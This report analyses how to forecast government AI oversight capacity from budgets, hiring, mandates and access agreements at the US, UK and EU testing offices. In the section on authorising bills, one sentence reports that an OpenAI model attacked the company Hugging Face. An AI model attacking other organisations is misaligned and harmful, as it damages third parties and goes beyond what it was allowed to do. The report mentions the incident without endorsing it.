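# Leading indicators for forecasting government AI oversight capacity

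## What oversight capacity is and how a signal can predict it

AI oversight capacity is a government office's ability to examine the most capable AI systems (frontier models) in time, reach sound findings, and have those findings affect what developers or ministers decide. Since 2023, governments have set up small offices to test and supervise these models. Developers plan releases around these offices and legislators decide how much to rely on them, so both want to know how capable the offices will be in one to three years. Forecasters therefore watch leading indicators, which are present conditions that help predict later capacity. Six are in common use: an office's budget, hiring, legal mandates and deadlines, computing power, access agreements with developers, and choice of leader.

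### Three offices

The US centre is a testing office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration announced it on 1 November 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's client note *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and officials said dropping "safety" reflected a shift of focus towards innovation and standards, MeriTalk reported. It was renamed again in autumn 2026, after a September order in which President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov reported in *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. NIST's web page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and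 Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes an office that signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. The page mentions no power to compel anyone. The centre began under a presidential order, without a statute of its own. A bill to put it into law cleared the House Science Committee only in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

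The UK institute also dates from 2023. It began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests models, does research and advises ministers, but it is not a regulator, and Britain has no law on frontier AI for it to enforce. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) attributes the institute's work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent. That dependence puts the institute in an awkward position, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. The committee proposed a separate regulator with legal powers, with the institute continuing to supply the technical evidence (Society for Computers & Law, *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety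 and Security Bill*).

The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, some months before the AI Act came into force, according to OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Unlike its American and British counterparts it can compel. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, goes through the powers it gained on 2 August 2026 over providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that serve many different tasks:

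- Article 91 of the Act lets the office demand documents.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if it asks.
- Article 93 lets it require a fix, a restriction or a withdrawal from the market.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that withholds documents or access can be fined up to 1 per cent or €7.5 million. Before that August date, the office could engage with providers only informally.

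### What counts as capacity

Oversight capacity has no official unit, but anyone can approximate it afterwards by looking up how many models an office tested before release, how long the tests took, what findings it published, and which decisions changed because of those findings.

The number of models tested has to be compared with the number released. Five tests in a year is a good record if developers released six frontier models and a poor one if they released thirty. The timing of the tests also matters. In 2026 the US centre assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but Z.ai had already released it on 16 June as an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download its trained parameters. The assessment was useful, but it did not involve pre-deployment access, which is a government's ability to test a model before its developer releases it.

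The time an office takes to review a model is informative only when compared with the developer's schedule. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An office that needs 50 days will often deliver its findings after the decision they were meant to inform. Delays would matter more under a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, which would make reviews compulsory and give the reviewing agency 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead.

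Published findings matter because outsiders can check whether they are sound, but the US centre shows that this measure needs careful reading. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun asking why in August. NIST has still issued guidance on incident readiness under the centre's newest name. According to the AP, the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed, such as the evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro that NIST had publicised in the spring. Those reports are the ones that bear on capacity, but their absence is only limited evidence of lost capacity, since an office can brief ministers or developers in private.

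Changed decisions are the hardest to establish. The UK institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks of AI, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement of 1 December 2026, announced a cabinet committee on AI chaired by Burnham. The letter seems to have had some influence, but Burnham had also been talking to the heads of AI companies, and a cyberattack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions. One commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* credited both the attack and the letter. A sensible rule is to count a decision when the person who made it names the finding, or when it departs from a plan already on record, and to mark the credit as shared when there is another obvious cause, as with Burnham's committee. A clearer case would be a developer delaying a release because a government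 test had found a problem.

Money and headcount are inputs, so they are not among the four measures. To test a model, an office needs skilled people, access to the model, machines to run it on and enough time, and whichever is scarcest limits how many models it can test. If an office sees two unreleased models a year, doubling its staff will still leave it testing two, perhaps more thoroughly. Britain's institute is close to this position. The Commons committee called it an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or action when public and company assessments differ.

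The EU office has the opposite problem. It has the legal right to see models, but Christoph judged it "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". Days before its powers took effect, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office still started quickly. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. But asking for documents takes far fewer people than testing a model, so the requests are weak evidence that the office can test models.

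### From promise to capacity

Capacity usually starts when a minister or president publicly promises an office or a sum of money. Officials turn the promise into a budget request or a bill, which the legislature may amend, shrink or leave unchanged. If it passes, the money or law is enacted. In the United States, a budget request is what the president asks for, an authorisation is what a law permits agencies to spend, and an appropriation is what Congress provides. News stories often confuse the three. When Congress cannot agree on full-year bills, it passes a continuing resolution, which generally holds spending near the previous year's level.

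A parent department may release enacted funding to the office late or only in part. Once the office has the money, it advertises posts, which take some months to fill. The fill rate is the share of advertised or authorised posts that are occupied on a given date. The new staff need access to models, and equipment to run them on, before they can do tests. Influence comes last, when somebody with the power to act reads a finding and acts differently because of it.

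A promise can stall at any of these points. When the US Department of Commerce named Elizabeth Kelly as first director of its new institute, its release, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, still described the institute as a body that "will be established". Bills stall more often. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of powerful AI systems, was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Even a date set in law can move when capacity is missing. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, and the amending law attributes this to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital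 Omnibus* (2026).

The six signals enter this chain at different points.

| Signal | Where it sits | What a test still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Request, enacted money, release of funds | Staff, access, equipment |
| Legal mandates and deadlines | Bill, enacted law | Funds and people to use the powers |
| Hiring | Posts advertised, people in post | Access and equipment |
| Computing power | Equipment, though it often first appears as an announcement | Staff and models to run |
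| Access agreements | Access, or a promise of it | A model that arrives in time, and staff |
| Who is in charge | People in post, with effects on every later link | Everything the other signals cover |

Early signals give more warning than later ones but fail more often, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each link leads to the next 85 per cent of the time and takes four months. An announcement is seven steps before completed tests, so it gives 28 months' warning and has a 0.85⁷, or about 32 per cent, chance of leading to them. Enacted funding is five steps away, which gives 20 months' warning and a 44 per cent chance. Staff in post are two steps away, which gives eight months and 72 per cent. Real links are neither equal nor independent. A government that badly wants an office will push it through every stage, and in that case multiplying the probabilities understates the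 announcement's reliability. Later signals should still be more reliable, because an early signal has to get through every link that a later one does, plus others.

Leadership fits the scheme least well, since a new chief can strengthen or break existing links. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports a plan to move three senior officials from the US centre to the White House. The move could leave the centre with fewer testers but bring its findings closer to decision-makers. Governments also skip links. The US and UK offices ran tests for years without statutory backing, and the EU office existed before its law was in force.

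### Judging a signal

A signal's usefulness to a forecaster depends on its lead time and on how often it gives false comfort or a false alarm. Lead time is the interval between the signal's appearance and the change in capacity it points to. A signal gives false comfort when it points to capacity that never develops, and a false alarm when it points to a loss that does not happen. The two errors need separate counts because false comfort leads people to rely on an office that cannot do the job, while a false alarm leads them to dismiss a capable one.

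A hypothetical record might contain ten budget requests for testing offices, five for an increase and five for a cut, along with the state of each office two years after its request.

| | Capacity rose | No change | Capacity fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise requested | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut requested | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Two of the five requested rises gave false comfort because capacity did not grow, and four of the five requested cuts gave a false alarm because capacity did not fall. Capacity fell after one of the five requested rises and one of the five requested cuts, so in this record the direction of the request did not help predict losses. It helped somewhat to predict gains, which followed three of the requested rises but only one of the requested cuts. If new tests began 14, 18 and 22 months after the three requested rises that were followed by gains, the average lead time was 18 months.

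The choice of signal depends on how far ahead it predicts as well as how accurate it is. Suppose the number of testers in post correctly predicted the direction of change in capacity nine times in ten, but only four months ahead. That signal would be of limited help for a two-year forecast, because the forecaster would first have to predict the number of testers. The budget request is wrong more often but is more useful for forecasting two years ahead.

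### Why the record is thin

The oldest of the three offices turned three in November 2026, so there are only a handful of usable cases per signal. The three successes in five cases in the invented table are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. The cases are also not independent, because the offices deal with many of the same developers and react to the same incidents. One month of alarming incidents can therefore affect budgets and bills in several capitals at once.

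Capacity can also grow in agencies that a forecaster isn't tracking. Trump's June 2026 order assigns the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, to run classified benchmarks for advanced models (Ropes & Gray, 2026), and the Gottheimer bill would also send its compulsory reviews to the NSA. A forecaster who tracked only the centre at NIST might record a decline while the government as a whole was testing more. A count of published findings would also miss much of the NSA's work.

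Officials can also stage signals. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) noted that the announcement coincided with the AI safety summit in Britain, which Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were attending. A summit is a good reason to announce an office on a particular day, but it doesn't help predict how the office will fare. A year after Biden's order, the department reported that it had "established, staffed and stood up" the institute, but it was describing its own work and didn't give the number of filled posts. Announcements and new names take little effort to produce. Filled posts are harder to fake, and published test reports are harder still because other researchers can try to repeat the tests.

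## The US centre's budget: what was requested and what arrived

The US centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Fiscal year 2024 began in October 2023. Over the three years, the presidency changed hands, the centre dropped "safety" from its name, the Biden administration requested more money for it, and the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the centre's parent agency by more than a quarter. A forecaster would have predicted the 2025 and 2026 figures correctly by ignoring these requests and repeating the previous year's amount.

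The president's request is still worth reading because it is usually the earliest budget signal with a number attached. Its record needs checking for both the centre and the NIST account that contains it, because Congress funds NIST account by account. That account, Scientific and Technical Research and Services, is NIST's largest and pays for its laboratories.

Most of the NIST totals below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025) and its successor, *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Both give figures only by account and have no line for the centre. The 2026 House figure is a subcommittee's, reported by MeriTalk. The 2027 House figure comes from *NIST Budget Update*, a slide deck by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal,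 2026), and the 2027 Senate figure comes from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and a dash marks a stage with no figure in these documents.

| Fiscal year | NIST: request | NIST: House | NIST: Senate | NIST: enacted | Centre: request | Centre: enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | – | – | 1,460.0 | none | 10 |
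| 2025 | – | – | – | 1,156.9 | – | 10 |
| 2026 | 833.4 | 1,280 | 1,604.5 | 1,847.1 | – | up to 10 |
| 2027 | 853.9 | 1,299.8 | about 1,100 | pending | 27 | pending |

The centre has no budget request for 2024 because the White House sent that year's budget to Congress in March 2023, about eight months before it announced the institute.

### A cut that Congress did not make

For 2026 the Trump administration requested $833.4 million for NIST, 28 per cent less than Congress had provided for 2025. Congress enacted $1,847.1 million, 60 per cent more than in 2025. Going by those totals, the request was a misleading indicator of a cut.

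Most of the increase, however, went to earmarks rather than NIST's own work. Earmarks are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects, usually outside the agency. Gates, who runs NIST's budget office, and Szakal, who directs its policy and planning, separated them out.

| $ millions | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
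| Industry programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Buildings and maintenance | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Total without earmarks | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |

Excluding earmarks, NIST's funding rose by 2.3 per cent in 2026, and all of the increase went to buildings. Funding for the laboratories, which includes the centre, fell by 1.6 per cent. The administration had requested a 17 per cent cut to that line, so the request matched the direction of the change but was about eleven times its size. The centre itself kept its $10 million.

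Earmarks distort the House figures too. In July 2025 a House subcommittee approved $1.28 billion for NIST, and MeriTalk reported that lawmakers had rejected the administration's cuts. But nearly $273 million of the $980 million in the research account was for community projects, which left about $707 million for the laboratories, within $2 million of the president's request. The House committee's bill for 2027 is similar, with $725.4 million for laboratories against a request of $729.2 million. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the shortfall against the 2026 level at $119 million.

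The president's request has been a much better guide to what House appropriators give the laboratories than to what becomes law. The 2026 act gave the laboratories $135 million more than the president had requested. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* credits the bipartisan result to negotiation with the Senate. A forecaster could subtract the earmarks from a House bill and expect the final figure to exceed the remainder, though one completed year is weak evidence for that rule.

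### A rise that a stopgap cancelled

The 2025 request, by contrast, was higher than the funding that arrived. The Biden administration sought more than the $10 million the institute had, but Congress never passed a full-year bill for the Department of Commerce. On 15 March 2025 President Trump signed a continuing resolution for the rest of the fiscal year, which held most accounts in that part of the budget at their 2024 level, and the institute's funding also stayed level.

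Under the same stopgap, NIST's total funding fell from $1,460.0 million to $1,156.9 million, and its research account fell by 21 per cent. The Congressional Research Service attributes those reductions to earmarks, which Congress left out of the stopgap. NIST was not losing anywhere near a fifth of its scientists.

Under a stopgap funding bill, neither requested cuts nor requested increases take effect. It therefore makes sense to estimate the chance that Congress will pass a full-year bill before examining the details of the request. In an election year, or with a divided Congress, that chance may be more useful for forecasting than the request.

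### Floors and ceilings

Congress passed a full-year bill for 2026, but late. Negotiators published the text on 5 January, the House passed it by 397 votes to 28, the Senate by 82 to 15, and Trump signed it on 23 January. Under the accompanying explanatory statement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on its AI research and measurement work and could spend "up to" $10 million on expanding that work through the centre.

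The first phrase sets a minimum for NIST's AI spending and the second a maximum for the centre, so NIST could have complied with both by spending $55 million on AI and giving the centre nothing. The act also bars agencies from reducing or redirecting money for any programme listed in the statement unless the appropriations committees agree beforehand. This protects a minimum but probably does much less for a maximum, since an agency that spends $4 million out of "up to" $10 million has not obviously cut anything.

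A forecast that treats a spending ceiling as the expected amount will tend to be too high, because the agency can spend less than the ceiling but not more. Suppose, with invented odds, that an agency has an 80 per cent chance of using all of a $10 million ceiling, a 15 per cent chance of using half and a 5 per cent chance of using none. The expected amount is $8.75 million. With a floor, the forecast will tend to be too low, because the agency can spend more but not less. A floor and a ceiling of the same size can produce the same spending in a year when the agency's leadership wants the programme, but only the floor is useful for predicting spending when the leadership doesn't want it.

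The ceiling has so far been a good guide to the centre's funding. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives the centre's existing base as $11 million and 2026 funding for the whole AI programme as $56.0 million. Each is $1 million above the figure in the agreement, and the extra million may be the same money in both. NIST's managers gave the AI programme slightly more than its floor and treated the centre's ceiling as roughly the amount to spend.

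That was NIST's choice, though people outside the agency often write as if Congress had made it. In April 2026 a letter to House appropriators from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations described the $10 million as "allocated" to the centre. FedScoop wrote that the centre "received" it, while Roll Call kept the words "up to". A series of the centre's budgets built from press reports will show three identical numbers, at least the last of which began as a maximum.

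### Money enacted but not spent

An appropriation allows an agency to commit money. The money counts as committed, or "obligated" in budget tables, only when the agency signs a contract, awards a grant or pays its staff. According to NIST's submission, Congress provided $51.0 million for NIST's AI programme in 2025, and NIST obligated $38.2 million, or 75 per cent.

By contrast, quantum research and biotechnology, in the same part of NIST, obligated 97 and 98 per cent of their money that year. The AI programme left $12.8 million uncommitted, more than the centre's entire annual budget. NIST does not split the figure between the centre and its other AI work, so the centre may have spent everything it had. Still, a new administration took over in 2025, reviewed the institute and renamed it, and a pause in contracts and hiring would be a natural result. Michael Kratsios, the president's science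 adviser, also told a House hearing in July 2026 that the government struggles to recruit people who can test models, because companies pay them much more.

Uncommitted money isn't necessarily lost. NIST's research account carried $81.0 million from 2025 into 2026. NIST planned to obligate $70.0 million for its AI programme in 2026, against $56.0 million of new money, so it evidently meant to catch up after a slow 2025. AI appropriations at NIST rose by 10 per cent from 2025 to 2026, but under this plan obligations would rise by 83 per cent. A forecaster who looked only at appropriations would miss both the slow year and the planned catch-up.

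Whether the plan held depends partly on how quickly the money came through. The 2026 act became law almost four months into the fiscal year, and agencies then had 45 days, until 9 March, to send the appropriations committees a spending plan. When Gates and Szakal presented their slides on 16 June, with three and a half months of the fiscal year left, their timeline still listed the 2026 spend plan as "under Executive Branch review". Such a review does not freeze all spending, and NIST could draw on carried-over money in the meantime. But a cautious manager would put off commitments such as a new testing contract or a batch of new posts until the plan was clear.

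The time between funding becoming law and tests starting therefore varies, and most of the delay comes after Congress votes. For 2026, at least 144 days passed between the president's signature and a settled plan, if the review was still open on the day of the presentation.

### Authorising bills

H.R. 9363, the bill to put the centre into law, would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Appropriators can provide less than the authorised amount, which FedScoop's report that the bill "provides $20 million" each year does not make clear. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, but that approval did not give the centre any money.

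Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the bill, called its figure insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. Roll Call and FedScoop both report that he withdrew the amendment on the grounds that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, had said that he supported a higher figure but did not want the funding question to hold up the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the increase. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

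Any account that says the majority blocked the funding amendment may be confusing it with another amendment from the same session. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said Republicans had threatened to pull a different bill, on data centres, if she offered an amendment on energy and water use, and she did not offer it.

The sponsor withdrew his amendment to increase the centre's budget, even though the chairman and the senior Democrat both said they wanted more money for it. For the forecast, this is not evidence of resistance to a bigger centre, as a block by the majority would have been. The obstacle was that nobody had an estimate of the cost. In July, a day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Obernolte told Kratsios that the true need would be "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more resources but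 did not give a figure.

Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would combine a statute for the centre with safety provisions for frontier models and would override many state AI laws. Overriding state laws makes the bill harder to pass, so the centre's funding would depend on a dispute unrelated to testing.

The centre can get money without any of these bills, and none of them would guarantee it. Appropriators funded it for three years without any statute in its name. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million for 2027, which is $7 million less than the White House has already requested for that year. If the bill became law unamended, a forecaster might still take it as good news for the centre. Appropriators can exceed an authorised level, and often fund programmes whose authorisation has lapsed, but a figure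 in law makes it easier for anyone who wants to spend less to argue for that amount.

An authorisation is better read as a sign of political support. A unanimous committee vote suggests that neither party wants to close the centre, which is relevant to whether it will exist in three years. The $100 million figure mostly shows what the centre's best-placed supporter thinks the work costs.

### Borrowed money

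Agencies can also get money from outside the annual spending bills. The Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration (GSA) oversees, pays for computing projects at civilian agencies, which are expected to repay some or all of the money. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that the fund has put more than $1.1 billion into 74 projects. From February 2024 the GSA required new projects to repay at least half, and since May 2025 it has given priority to full repayment, with exceptions for urgent work.

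NIST's budget submission records a 2025 transfer of $4.3 million from the GSA to the research account for "IT modernization". It does not assign the money to the centre or give the terms of the transfer. If even part of it went to the centre's testing systems, that would be a significant sum for an office with $10 million a year, and it would not appear in any of the appropriations figures above.

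A loan is weaker evidence of future capacity than an appropriation of the same size, because the borrower has to repay it from later budgets. An office with a flat $10 million a year that borrowed $4 million and repaid it evenly over the following four years would have $14 million in the first year and $9 million in each of the next four. Someone who saw only the first year would predict growth. The money might still be well spent if it bought lasting equipment, since testing needs secure computers as much as it needs staff. But the fund is unlikely to support the centre for long. Congress gave the fund $5 million for 2026, and the House and Senate bills for 2027 both propose the same amount, which has to serve the whole government.

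### What the White House asked for in 2027

The 2027 request would cut NIST's overall budget but increase funding for the centre. The administration asked for $853.9 million for NIST, which is less than half the 2026 total, or 28 per cent less when earmarks are excluded. Funding would fall by 32 per cent for quantum research and 35 per cent for biotechnology. AI is the only NIST programme that would get an increase above inflation, with $16.1 million more, all of it for the centre.

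NIST would use $11 million of the increase to rapidly test American and foreign models for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. The other $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models. The increase would add 34 posts and raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million. Gates and Szakal put the total at $28 million. The difference seems to come from inflation, since they measure the AI programme's growth from the 2026 figure of $56.0 million, while the submission starts from an inflation-adjusted $56.9 million.

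A forecaster would expect the centre to more than double based on its own budget line alone, but to shrink based on the NIST total alone. The centre's own line deserves more weight because it reflects a deliberate choice to protect one office while cutting nearly everything around it. The total still matters because the centre relies on NIST to hire people, sign contracts and run buildings and computer systems, and NIST may do all of that more slowly as it loses more than a quarter of its budget.

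NIST also attached a performance measure to the request that is easier to check than those in most budget documents. It counts published reports on rapid tests of frontier models.

| Reports published | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Without it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An extra $16 million would buy four more reports in 2027, at about $4 million each. By 2029 the same annual sum would buy seven, at about $2.3 million each, presumably because new staff take time to become productive. These averages overstate the cost of a report, since the money also pays for private briefings, research and work on standards.

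The table is a useful baseline for forecasting. Without new money, NIST expects four reports in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Even four now looks doubtful, because the Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations. If the centre publishes none, the lack of new money will not explain it, because NIST's estimate of four, in the lower row of the table, already assumes no increase.

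### The 2027 bills and the December stopgap

Congress has again rejected most of the proposed cuts, at least on paper. The House Appropriations Committee approved its Commerce, Justice and Science bill on a party-line vote in May 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The Senate Appropriations Committee had voted on its equivalent bill on 17 July the year before, but in 2026 it did not post its text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), until 12 November. The text was marked as a draft in preparation for a committee vote. In mid-November the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when that vote would take place, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

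The Senate committee's summary lists $1.1 billion for NIST and names AI among the fields the money should support, but it includes no figure for the centre. The bill does show that senators will sometimes accept most of a requested increase in this part of the budget. For the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, the White House asked for $450 million, up from $235 million, and the Senate bill provides $414 million. The centre may not be treated the same way, but a $16 million increase is small by comparison and has supporters in both parties.

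The bill would have to pass first, and by 30 November none of the twelve annual spending bills for 2027 had become law. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. A stopgap that Trump signed on 2 September is funding the government and expires on 11 December. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* called another stopgap seemingly inevitable. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quoted Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator, as saying he heard nobody talking about finishing the full-year bills.

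The argument is mostly about how long the next stopgap should last. The White House has suggested 31 March. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee, prefers February and would attach some uncontroversial full-year bills. Patty Murray, her counterpart in the Senate, wants a stopgap for everything to give Democrats the most leverage over 2027 spending, as Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reported. Republicans lose control of both chambers on 3 January. Some Democrats also want the stopgap to restrict money for the war in Iran, and that demand is the most likely cause of a shutdown. On 3 December, odds on the betting site Polymarket implied a 17.5 per cent chance of a shutdown by 12 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

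At last year's rate of $10 million, the centre gets about $2 million for the period from 1 October to 11 December, and an extension to 31 March would raise that to about $5 million. If Congress then passed a full-year bill on 1 April with the whole $27 million, the centre would have $22 million to commit in six months. That is more than twice what it has had in any full year, and NIST's AI programme as a whole committed only about three-quarters of its money over the whole of 2025. Some of the centre's money would probably not be committed until 2028, if its terms allowed that, and the tests it paid for would come later still.

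If Congress relies on stopgap funding for the whole year, as it did in 2025, the centre's budget would stay at about $10 million until 30 September 2027, and the request would have overstated its funding for the second time in three years. It is unclear whether the change of majority makes this more or less likely. Democrats have shown support for a larger centre, but they oppose the president's overall budget for NIST, and the centre's increase will be a tiny item in their negotiations with him.

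The one way for the money to arrive sooner is through an anomaly, a clause in a stopgap that lets a particular programme spend above the previous year's rate. The White House sent Congress a list of the anomalies it wanted in late November. News reports mentioned items for missile defence, submarines, wildfires, the Artemis moon programme and a rule on hemp products. The administration could still ask for an anomaly for the centre, and its inclusion in the December stopgap would be the first sign in four budgets that the centre's funding was about to change.

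## Hiring at the EU AI Office and in the US government

Congress can give an office money in one vote, but filling its posts takes months or years. The EU AI Office is a good case for measuring this delay because the European Commission announced a staffing target when it set up the office, and officials have given several staff counts since.

### Two years to reach 140

On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced that the AI Office would employ more than 140 people. They would be in place when the office began work on 16 June, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). But in December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, put the staff at about 85. By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 people, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen,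 the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a Polish MEP that it had more than 140, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In August a Commission official put the total at about 145, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

| Date | Staff in the whole office | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | more than 140 (planned) | Commission announcement |
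| December 2024 | about 85 | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | Transformer |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | Virkkunen |
| August 2026 | about 145 | Commission official |

The office was 24 months late if the delay is counted from 16 June 2024 to Virkkunen's answer, but the true delay may be shorter. In May 2026 the European Commission's *European AI Office* web page still listed more than 125 staff, the same figure as the previous autumn, so the page was probably out of date. The office could have passed 140 staff at any point between autumn 2025 and June 2026, which puts the delay between 15 and 24 months.

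The announcement therefore gave the right size for the office but the wrong date. In 2024, it would have been a good forecast of the office's size in 2026.

The office's growth also slowed, from about 40 people added in the nine months to autumn 2025 to about 15 in the nine months after that. In autumn 2025 it planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160, but by the following August it had added about 20. These figures are approximate, because "more than 125" could mean 126 or 134, but rounding can't explain a shortfall of around 15 people eight months after the deadline.

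### Who works on frontier models

The office's total headcount is a weak indicator of its ability to examine frontier models, because four of its six units do other work, including robotics, health and AI for social good. The two that matter for enforcement are Regulation and Compliance (A.2) and AI Safety (A.3), which deals with the most capable models. Together they had 71 people in late July 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, or about half of the office.

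Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, complained that the Commission had promised 80 extra staff for the AI Act in December 2023, but this mixing meant the new people seemed to be spread across the whole office, with only about 30 of the 85 working on the Act. If his 30 were roughly the people in A.2 and A.3, those units more than doubled in 19 months while the office grew by about 70 per cent, so the growth in total staff would have understated the growth in enforcement staff.

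Published staff counts for the safety unit alone range from about 35 to more than 40. Virkkunen gave more than 40 in June 2026, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan gave 36 at the end of July. Politico gave 37, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) repeat that figure, so they aren't independent evidence. Théophile Touzet, an AI researcher, estimated about 35 in August. The New York Times gave about 40 in late September, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

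These counts most likely cover different people. Virkkunen referred to staff members, which could include national experts on loan from their governments, while Politico counted officials. Some people may also have left in June and July. The counts range from about 35 to the low 40s, and they do not show that the unit lost staff in July and recovered in September. It is safe to conclude that the unit's size barely changed during the summer in which it gained its legal powers.

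### The 2026 recruitment round

On 31 July 2026, two days before those powers took effect, the AP reported that the EU was expanding the office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. Politis, citing a Commission briefing from the same week, reported about 40 additional posts that would become available during 2027. Readers of the AP story could easily have assumed that the 38 people were about to start work.

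The number 38 probably comes from the staffing statement attached to the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, which is among the Council of the EU's documents. The Commission estimated that new tasks under the amended law would need 53 full-time staff, and it planned to move 15 people from other work in the office and recruit 38. Earlier that month, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, had reported a plan to hire all 53, overstating the planned growth by 15.

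The Commission justified these posts by the office's new duties under the amended law, which are to supervise AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. That work includes handling complaints, incidents and documents for a large number of products. The Commission expects it to help with evaluating models too, but counting all 38 recruits as extra testers of frontier models would overstate the increase in testing staff.

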